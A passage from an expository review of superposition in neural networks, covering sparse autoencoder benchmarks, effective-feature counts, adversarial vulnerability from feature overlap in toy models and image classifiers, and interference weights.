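With the true directions (top row), the autoencoder always misses one feature when both are active. Tilting the "dog" latent towards "golden retriever" is the autoencoder's version of constructive interference. It makes the latent slightly wrong for other dogs but nearly right for retrievers, which cuts the expected error by more than half.

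Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare only the first two rows, but the third, which gives the combination of the two features its own latent, is better still. Allowing two latents per input would reduce the error of the true directions to zero as well, but they would still use more latents on average (1.2 instead of 0.8), so a sparsity penalty would still favor the combination. In a related problem called feature absorption, the general "dog" latent does not activate on retrievers because a more specific latent activates instead.

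#### Why the sign follows the correlation

Suppose L0 is too low, so that latent 1 sometimes stays silent when feature 1 is active. Let $r_1$ be the part of feature 1's value that latent 1 misses. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature 1's direction to latent 2 helps if latent 2's activation, $a_2$, predicts $r_1$. The decoder bias already supplies the average of what is missing, so the best amount is roughly the slope of a regression line:

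$$\varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_2, r_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(a_2)}.$$

This is positive for features that tend to occur together, negative for features that tend to occur apart, and zero for independent features like those in the experiments.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when an autoencoder is allowed too few latents, the true directions are not even a local minimum of the error. Their proof assumes an autoencoder without biases, in which case the slope becomes $\mathbb{E}[a_2r_1]/\mathbb{E}[a_2^2]$. This is never negative, so the proof implies positive mixing even for independent features. The proof explains why training moves away from the correct solution, but the negative components probably depend on the bias.

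#### Fifty features

In a larger data set with 50 features and an average of 11 active at once, an autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong. This last autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features and limited to the same L0. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here they would choose the incorrect one.

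The starting L0 also affected the result. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder found the true features, but when it rose from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Because mixed latents share components, their directions overlap more. The average absolute cosine between pairs of learned directions was lowest at the correct L0, and this roughly held when the researchers packed the 50 features into 40 dimensions. In autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2b, this measure rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, where the latents also worked best for classifying text. Most publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The measure is more useful for ruling out L0 values that are far too low than for finding the exact optimum, because its curve is often flat over a wide range.

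### Reading, identifying and using a feature

"Recovering a feature" can mean several things. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, and three of those claims are easy to confuse here: that some decoder can read the feature's value, that a method has identified its direction, and that the network uses it.

A feature's value can be read from the latents even when its direction has not been identified. In the last row of the dog table, one can tell from the latents exactly which features are active, since "dog" is active whenever either latent is, but the second latent's direction is a blend of two features. Knowing the features' directions also does not guarantee that their values can be read. In the earlier colour example, someone who knows the directions for red, green and blue still cannot tell medium salmon from dark red, because both produce the same hidden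 vector.

Other researchers found that autoencoders trained on small toy models can learn combinations of the specified features instead of the individual features. A commenter questioned whether this was a mistake. Two features span a plane, which has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions, and nothing in the autoencoder's training data indicates which pair the experimenter intended. A toy model's true features can be identified only if their statistics distinguish them from other descriptions of the same data, for example if the features are active separately.

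Whether the network uses a feature is a separate question, which the 2022 data could not be used to answer because there was no network. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the activation along a learned direction and checking how the output changes. In one informal experiment, a researcher did this for every well-represented feature in a reproduction of the standard toy model. The similarity between learned and true directions correlated at only 0.66 with how specifically the learned directions affected the output.

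### Benchmarks that combine several difficulties

Real features differ in frequency and magnitude and are also correlated. SynthSAEBench, the data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, combines these properties and adds a hierarchy. It arranges 10,880 features in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Siblings are never active together, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. A child's value scales with its parent's. On average, 34 features are active at once.

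Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on these data, with L0 ranging from 15 to 45. They gave each autoencoder 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because they expect autoencoders for language models to have far fewer latents than features too. They used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected the feature that its direction matched best. This score combines the fraction of the latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of the feature's occurrences that it catches. A perfect detector scores 1.

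No type of autoencoder averaged more than about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the same hidden vectors averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The classifiers were trained with correct labels, which the autoencoders lacked, but their score shows that a simple readout could recover the values and that the autoencoders missed some of them. Raising L0 made the latents detect more feature occurrences but also produce more false positives.

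The best detectors came from Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first 128 latents, the first 512 and the first 2,048 must each reconstruct the input without the rest. This encourages the early latents to represent general features. Matryoshka autoencoders had a relatively high reconstruction error. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the lowest error but recovered the features poorly.

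More superposition made this mismatch worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the true features less well. The other types explained less of the variance. The researchers conclude that a more flexible encoder can exploit accidental overlaps between directions without learning the features.

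They also changed other properties of the data one at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlations | Lower reconstruction error for most types, slightly worse detection |
| More varied patterns of correlation | Almost no effect |
| More variable magnitudes | Directions closer to the true ones, worse detection |
| Deeper hierarchy | Same general ranking of autoencoders |

The result for magnitudes partly answers the objection to the 2022 experiment. Large values make a feature's direction easier to find, but small values are hard to distinguish from interference. The researchers could not explain why autoencoders with a plain L1 penalty found the most accurate directions when magnitudes varied most. They changed one property at a time, so their results do not show whether, for example, correlations do more harm when magnitudes also vary.

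SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a direction, which may not be true of real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as a strength for finding faults, because if an autoencoder fails even when the assumption holds, nonlinear features cannot explain the failure.

#### Checking the scores used for language models

The true features of language models are not known, so researchers judge autoencoders for these models by indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench, where the features are known, to check three of these scores on 35 trained autoencoders and one built artificially from the true features.

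Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a property from a few latents, performed best. In one version of the test, its rank correlation with the accuracy of the learned directions was 0.87. It was less useful for distinguishing among good autoencoders. Nearly all of them detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

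Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one category leaves others intact. At its usual setting, its scores had essentially no correlation with the accuracy of the directions. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether deleting latents can remove a bias from a classifier. Its scores ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2b, Chanin found that both scores could fall as training continued and recommends against using either.

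### Counting features and comparing networks

Toy models can also validate measurements that researchers build on top of sparse autoencoders. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to estimate how many features a layer represents. They add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share $\pi_j$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

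$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_j \pi_j\ln\pi_j\Big).$$

If five latents have equal shares, $F$ is 5. In a layer with two neurons, that is 2.5 effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as superposition. In toy models, where they could check the result, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. They then used it on trained networks, including some with adversarial training.

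Unequal use of features lowers $F$, so it is not an exact count even when the correlation is high. If ten features have equal magnitude and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, $F$ is about 7.3 even with a perfect autoencoder. A layer that stored all ten in eight neurons would have a ratio below 1, despite holding more features than dimensions. Autoencoder errors, such as latents that mix or split features, also affect $F$. The measure is therefore safer for comparing similar networks than for deciding whether a single network has superposition.

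Comparing two networks directly is also difficult, because they can represent the same features but look different neuron by neuron. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated this effect in a simple case. If each neuron in one network responds to a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes $n$ features equally, the best match between neurons has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 for three features.

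Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of toy models with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two models in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, yet they distributed their shared features across neurons in different ways. The researchers matched neurons between the two models to maximize their average correlation, then did the same with the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on each model.

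Matching latents instead of neurons raised the score sharply for the models with 16 and 32 neurons. Some of this gain may not be due to superposition, since rotating perpendicular features also lowers the match between neurons. With 8 neurons the score fell, perhaps because the two models had kept different features. With 32 neurons, both models represented nearly all 64 features and the score came close to 1. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to the autoencoders' reconstruction errors.

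## What the toy results explain in real models

Researchers don't know the true features of real networks, but they can still look for side effects of superposition. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network fail. For example, an attacker can make changes to a photograph of a truck that a person wouldn't notice but that cause an image classifier to label it a car.

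### How overlap helps an attacker

Sparsity keeps interference small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly activate every feature whose direction overlaps with $w_i$, choosing the sign of each change so that they all push the output for feature $i$ the same way.

If the attacker's total change to the input has length $\eta$, the most it can move the readout for feature $i$ before the ReLU is

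$$\eta\,\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}=\frac{\eta\,|w_i|^2}{\sqrt{D_i}}.$$

The same sum determines how much input noise can change a readout. If a feature has a dimension to itself, its readout can change by at most $\eta$. With 100 unit vectors spread evenly through 20 dimensions, $D_i = 1/5$ and the limit rises to about $2.2\eta$. At that limit, a fifth of the change comes from altering feature $i$ itself, and the rest comes from the 99 other inputs, each altered by about a fifth as much.

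Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes the standard toy model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using attack vectors up to a tenth as long as the average input vector. They first searched for attacks by following the gradient of the loss, but with very sparse features most outputs were zero, where a ReLU has no gradient. So they calculated the best attack on each feature and kept the one that did the most damage. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

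*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the experiment to 30 models with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, varying the activation probability from 1 to 0.1. With the calculated attacks, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. This correlation is weaker confirmation than its size suggests, because the formula above already ties the squared change in the attacked output to $1/D_i$, which equals the number of features per dimension when features are evenly spread.

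In their main experiments, Gorton and Lewis used a more conventional attack that adds a little random noise and then takes one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose overall, but it dropped sharply where the features formed antipodal pairs. The researchers could not fully explain the drop, but they suspect that some patterns of overlap are harder to exploit than others, even at the same number of features per dimension.

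Changing the activation probability also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis therefore tried the reverse experiment, adversarial training, in which half of the training loss came from attacked inputs. The resulting models were less vulnerable to attack and had fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar effect, but they needed attacks with a norm 80% of the input's to remove superposition completely.

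### Attacks on known classes

In a classifier, some of the relevant directions are known even in a real network. The last layer has one direction per class, and the score for a class is the dot product of that direction with the hidden vector. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used this to study adversarial attacks, first in toy models and then in image classifiers, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the retitled version of their paper on correlated inputs and geometry.

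Each toy input contains evidence for $n$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the evidence linearly into $m$ dimensions, then computes a score for each class. The researchers recalculated the correct label after each attack, so an attack did not count as a success if it changed which class had the most evidence.

A network can represent four classes in two dimensions as two pairs of opposite directions, with class 1 opposite class 3 and class 2 opposite class 4. If $x_i$ is the evidence for class $i$, the score for class 1 is $x_1 - x_3$ and the score for class 2 is $x_2 - x_4$. With evidence (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), the network correctly chooses class 1. Adding 0.15 to the evidence for class 3 lowers the score for class 1 to 0.45, so the network chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. If all four directions were perpendicular,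 the evidence for class 3 could not have affected this choice.

The most efficient attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes the input for class $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i\cdot(w_t-w_s),$$

if the model reads and writes each class along the same direction, as the trained toy models roughly did. When the researchers ran a standard multi-step gradient attack, its changes closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. A gradient attack on a nearly linear network should find something close to this direction, however, so the match does not by itself show that superposition made the network vulnerable.

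Their control experiments give more direct evidence about the cause. When the width equalled the number of classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the width fixed, adding classes made the models less robust. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others during training, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

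They also asked why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Attacks transferred more often when correlated inputs led separately trained models to arrange their features similarly. The transfer rate was 5% with uncorrelated inputs, 33% with inputs correlated in pairs and 98% when correlations linked all the classes. This supports Elhage and colleagues' earlier suggestion that shared data statistics could make attacks transferable.

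Overlap can make a classifier vulnerable only if it favours one class over another. It favours none when three classes form a triangle in two dimensions. Each score is then 1.5 times that class's own evidence minus half of the total evidence. The subtracted amount is the same for all three classes, so the class with the most evidence always scores highest, and no attack can succeed under the researchers' definition.

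#### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They measured how each attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between these changes and the overlaps was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

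A similar change appeared without a narrow layer. The original networks had 384 dimensions before the final scores, but stronger weight decay concentrated their activity in fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These results show that class overlaps shape an attack's effect on the scores, but they explain less about why the attack works. Every score is a dot product with the hidden vector, so moving that vector from the truck direction towards the car direction changes the other scores according to their overlaps, whatever made the move possible. In two dimensions, the vector has few other ways to move. Shi and colleagues also note that robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. Networks with ten dimensions for ten classes had much less overlap but were still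 easy to attack.

That is evidence that class overlap in the last layer is not the only cause. Superposition in earlier layers could still contribute, and so could causes unrelated to superposition, such as fragile patterns in the training data. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

### Why the measures of superposition disagree

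If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, making a network robust should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis tested this on versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They fitted sparse autoencoders to each version and found lower reconstruction errors for the more robust versions, given the same number of active latents. They took this to mean less superposition, since activations with fewer features and less interference would be easier to reconstruct.

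They also found that attacked images activated more latents than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The multi-step result fits the idea that an attack slightly activates many features, but an autoencoder might also need more latents for any input unlike its training data.

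Bereska and colleagues tested the same prediction with their entropy-based count of effective features and got mixed results. They adversarially trained networks of several types and sizes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The count as much as doubled on tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. It was more likely to rise in wider networks, and it fell in the narrowest ones.

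One proposal is that a network with spare capacity becomes more robust by adding features, while a network without it has to give some up. Both could happen in the same network. In a ResNet-18 of standard width, adversarial training cut the number of features by up to half in the early layers and raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Some results do not fit this explanation. For example, mild adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features while stronger training lowered it.

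The studies used three different substitutes for the amount of superposition.

| Measure | Change under adversarial training | Another possible cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared length of the feature directions, divided by the number of dimensions (Gorton and Lewis, toy models) | Fell | Shorter directions for the same features |
| Autoencoder error at a fixed number of active latents (Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18) | Fell | Activations that are simpler for some other reason |
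| Effective features per neuron (Bereska and colleagues) | Rose or fell | More or less even use of the same features |

Each measure can change while the number of features stays the same. If the squared length of every direction in a toy model falls by 20%, the first measure also falls by 20%, although the features and the angles between them don't change. The third measure rises when the features are used more evenly. In the earlier example with ten features, the effective count rises from about 7.3 to 10 if the features all have the same frequency instead of following Zipf's law.

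The measures can also disagree because they describe different properties of a network. Adversarial training could add features and still make activations easier to reconstruct, for instance if each input activated fewer features. The two ResNet studies also used different data and attacks. As the triangle shows, an attack on a particular decision depends on which overlaps favour one outcome, and an overall count doesn't identify those overlaps.

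Together, the studies establish a mechanism in toy models but do not show how much of the vulnerability of ordinary networks it explains. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause, but acknowledge that they could not change superposition in ResNet18 and observe the effect on robustness.

### Interference weights

The connections that an attacker exploits also make it hard to describe a network's normal behaviour. Suppose researchers have correctly identified the features in two successive layers. To find out how strongly each feature in the first layer affects each feature in the second, they can trace the path between them through the network's real weights. The result is called a virtual weight because no single number stored in the network corresponds to it.

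If both layers are in superposition, nearly every pair of features gets a nonzero virtual weight, including unrelated pairs. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted weights interference weights. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting.

The standard model already contains such weights. Its task is to copy each feature to its own output, and the virtual weights are the entries of $W^TW$. In the regular pentagon, five virtual weights do the copying. The other twenty connect different features, and ten of them equal 0.309 while ten equal $-0.809$.

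The two-feature example shows why training does not remove them. With $W = [1, -1]$, the virtual weights are

$$W^TW=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting both $-1$ entries to zero would make the model perfect, because the two features would no longer cancel when both are active. But the network stores only the two numbers in $W$, and no choice of two numbers gives the values 1, 0, 0 and 1. Interference weights are therefore unavoidable when the model fits both features into one dimension.

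#### What the toy model shows

Olah and colleagues trained a model with 100 features, 20 dimensions and an activation probability of 0.02. They stopped training early because this made the result look more like a real language model. To separate useful virtual weights from interference, they set each one to zero and measured the change in loss. Removing a useful weight increases the loss, while removing an interference weight lowers it or makes little difference.

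In two toy models trained from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared how features in two small language models affected the predicted next token. The toy result supports the view that many of the inconsistent weights in the language models were also interference.

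In this first toy model, the useful weights were also much larger than the rest, so one could ignore small weights. That would not work for the language models. For one of their features, which responds to base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), the useful weights overlapped in size with weights that looked like interference.

A second toy model reproduced this overlap. It had to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+v)$ for a sparse matrix $A$, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The features came in eight blocks, and about 10% of the possible connections within each block were real, so only about 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights corresponded to real connections. The overlap required a carefully chosen target and did not persist when the model was trained to convergence.

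#### Why they hinder the analysis of whole circuits

Interpretability researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying one input at a time and tracing only the features active on it, which excludes most of the interference weights. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding these weights was the main reason Anthropic developed its attribution graphs, which work this way. But predicting what a network will do on untried inputs requires understanding the weights themselves, and the interference weights vastly outnumber the useful ones.

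Testing virtual weights individually is impractical in a large model, because two layers with 34 million features each would have about a quadrillion of these weights between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tried signs of usefulness that take less compute to check, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. These missed many useful weights but were better at finding the ones that mattered most for the loss.

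Whether one can safely ignore the interference weights depends on the purpose. A description without them might capture what the network learned to do, but it would omit connections that an attacker could use. Olah and colleagues think such a description is probably good enough for judging whether a model is aligned with its developers' intentions, though they are not fully convinced.

It can also be unclear which weights to ignore. In the text model of Prieto and colleagues, "December" raises the output for "Christmas" because their directions overlap. A larger model with room for every word would copy each word separately, so compared with that ideal, the connection is interference. But the trained model uses context to recover "Christmas", so deleting the connection would probably increase the loss, which makes it useful by the loss-based definition.

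In a model with two sets of 100 features that were never active together, Olah and colleagues also found that the virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were strongly negative. Interference therefore partly reflects which features occur together. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later studied the subject in a real but very small network.

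### Features with more than one dimension

Everything so far assumes that a feature is a single direction with a single value. Some representations in language models don't fit this description, such as the circles for weekdays and months. A position on a circle needs two coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which have to be read together. Shi and colleagues cite another case, in which a language model represents the count along a curve during a task that involves counting.

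When a feature lies on a curve, a sparse autoencoder still approximates it with a set of straight directions. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle and the autoencoder has 12 latents spaced 30 degrees apart. A point halfway between two latents is 15 degrees from each, so a reconstruction with one latent misses $\sin^2 15^\circ$, or about 7%, of the point's squared length. With 24 latents, the worst error falls to about 2%. The number of latents therefore depends on how much error one accepts, and treating each latent as a feature would count one circular feature as 12 or 24.

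This limits what the standard toy model can describe. For example, the dimensionality $D_i$ has no obvious meaning for a feature that occupies a plane. The superposition hypothesis can still hold in such cases because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it requires only that *some* features are linear. Some apparent exceptions, such as the weekday circle in Llama that behaved like seven separate features, may also fit the standard model.

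### Sign patterns in toy models and transformers

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, directly compared a toy model with transformers by measuring the same property in both. They recorded only whether each hidden dimension was positive or negative, then calculated the mutual information between the signs of pairs of dimensions, which is how much knowing one sign reduces uncertainty about the other. It ranges from 0 bits, when the signs are independent, to 1 bit, when one sign fully determines the other and positive and negative are equally common.

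| Model | Hidden dimensions | Features represented | Average mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow toy models | 5 | 16 to 17 | 0.043 to 0.071 |
| Wider toy models | 20 | 41 to 46 | 0.0056 to 0.0063 |
| Transformers | 2,560 to 5,120 | unknown | 0.0005 to 0.0036 |

Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that transformers are not under the pressure that produces superposition in narrow toy models, though they do not claim to refute superposition. The wider toy models are evidence against this interpretation. Their mutual information is about a tenth of the narrow models' and not far above the range for transformers, yet they still store more than two features per dimension.

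Mathematically, we should also expect weak dependence between hidden dimensions even with heavy superposition. If independent features have equal variance and their directions form a tight frame, the hidden dimensions are exactly uncorrelated, however many features the layer stores per dimension. If many features are also active at once, the hidden vector is roughly Gaussian, so the signs of its dimensions are nearly independent too. Weak dependence between dimensions therefore does not show that each feature has its own dimension.

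The same problem affects the study's more striking results. In transformers, the researchers could detect 175 chosen concepts, such as animals and emotions, from signs alone. But the same approach recovered 88% to 100% of the represented features in toy models that were definitely in superposition, so its success cannot show that a network lacks superposition. Their automatic search found 37,000 to 682,000 concepts per catalogue. If each were a separate feature, the transformers would hold far more features than dimensions. But the number depends on a threshold for merging similar concepts, and the researchers do not treat it as a total.

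### Why nobody can say how common superposition is

Many networks have more outputs than dimensions in their final layer, so the directions for some outputs must overlap. As Stevinson and colleagues note, ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B computes scores for over 128,000 tokens from 4,096. But designers chose these classes and tokens, and the features inside the network may not resemble them.

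For the inner layers, one would need to know how many features there are. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Many latents in the larger two never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Without those, the paper's figures imply that about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million latents were in use, with no sign of levelling off. Some of the additional latents probably represent rarer features, while others may be fragments of features the smaller autoencoders had already found. Templeton and colleagues describe even their largest set as incomplete.

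The toy results also depend on how often each feature occurs, and errors in identifying features lead to errors in estimating their frequencies. Suppose an autoencoder splits one feature with an activation probability of 0.2 into two latents that each activate with probability 0.1. In the two-feature phase diagram, a feature a tenth as important as its partner should share a dimension with it if its activation probability is below about 0.18, and be dropped otherwise. The split would therefore change the prediction from dropping the feature to storing it.

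Importance is even harder to measure. In a toy model, the experimenter sets it, but a language model's loss has no separate term for each feature. Researchers can measure how much a trained network relies on a latent by deleting it and seeing how much the predictions get worse. The toy model's central predictions are about which features a network keeps and which it drops, but researchers can't run this test on the dropped features, because those leave no trace in the network's activations.

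None of the indirect evidence fills this gap. Adversarial vulnerability has other possible causes, and researchers must identify the features before they can look for interference weights. A good fit to a scaling law or low mutual information between dimensions is compatible with different numbers of features.

### Whether to use the toy model as a guide

The best argument for the toy model is that it produces superposition under only a few conditions. Sharing dimensions lowers the loss if a network benefits from more features than its layers have dimensions, the features are rarely active together, and a nonlinearity can remove small errors. Language models seem to meet these conditions. Elhage and colleagues mention that models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, whose names must make up far less than one in a million tokens. A network that gave each of these people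 a separate neuron would leave most of its capacity unused on almost every input.

The toy model has also led researchers to patterns they then found elsewhere. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that many neurons in language models respond most strongly to one feature and more weakly to others, as neurons in the absolute-value network do. Other examples are the structure of attacks on vision transformers and the inconsistent weights in small language models.

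A result from Bereska and colleagues supports the role of sparsity in superposition. They compressed, in steps, the hidden layers of transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. These tasks probably use most of their features on every input, and the toy model predicts little superposition for such dense features. The number of effective features never exceeded the number of dimensions, and once the two were equal, further compression damaged performance.

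Language models are not trained to reconstruct a list of independent features with squared error, as the toy model is. Several toy results also change with the setup. For instance, changing only how errors were penalized determined whether a network computed half of its functions or approximated all of them. A result from one toy model may therefore not transfer even to another toy model.

A deeper objection is that the theory can explain almost anything as long as the features' frequencies and importances are unknown. For example, one can explain why two features share a dimension by assuming that they are rare or similar in importance, and explain why they don't by assuming the opposite. Testing the theory requires measuring these quantities independently, which so far has been possible mainly with synthetic data.

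These objections apply more strongly to numerical predictions than to the basic mechanism. Researchers can reasonably use toy models to find out what superposition *can* do. They can also use them to expose faults in interpretability tools, because a tool that fails when the features are known deserves little trust when they are unknown. They have much less reason to expect a particular threshold or shape to carry over to a language model.

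One of Elhage and colleagues' 2022 predictions was that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary networks. An ordinary network runs every neuron on every input, so sharing neurons between rare features saves computation. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few blocks of neurons at a time, so extra neurons add less computation. The prediction would be a good test because it concerns a change in architecture, but Shi and colleagues found no study that tested it directly. The closest study they describe split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. The networks became more accurate and their neurons less polysemantic, but random splits worked nearly as well as deliberate ones, so the benefit may not have come from separating particular features.
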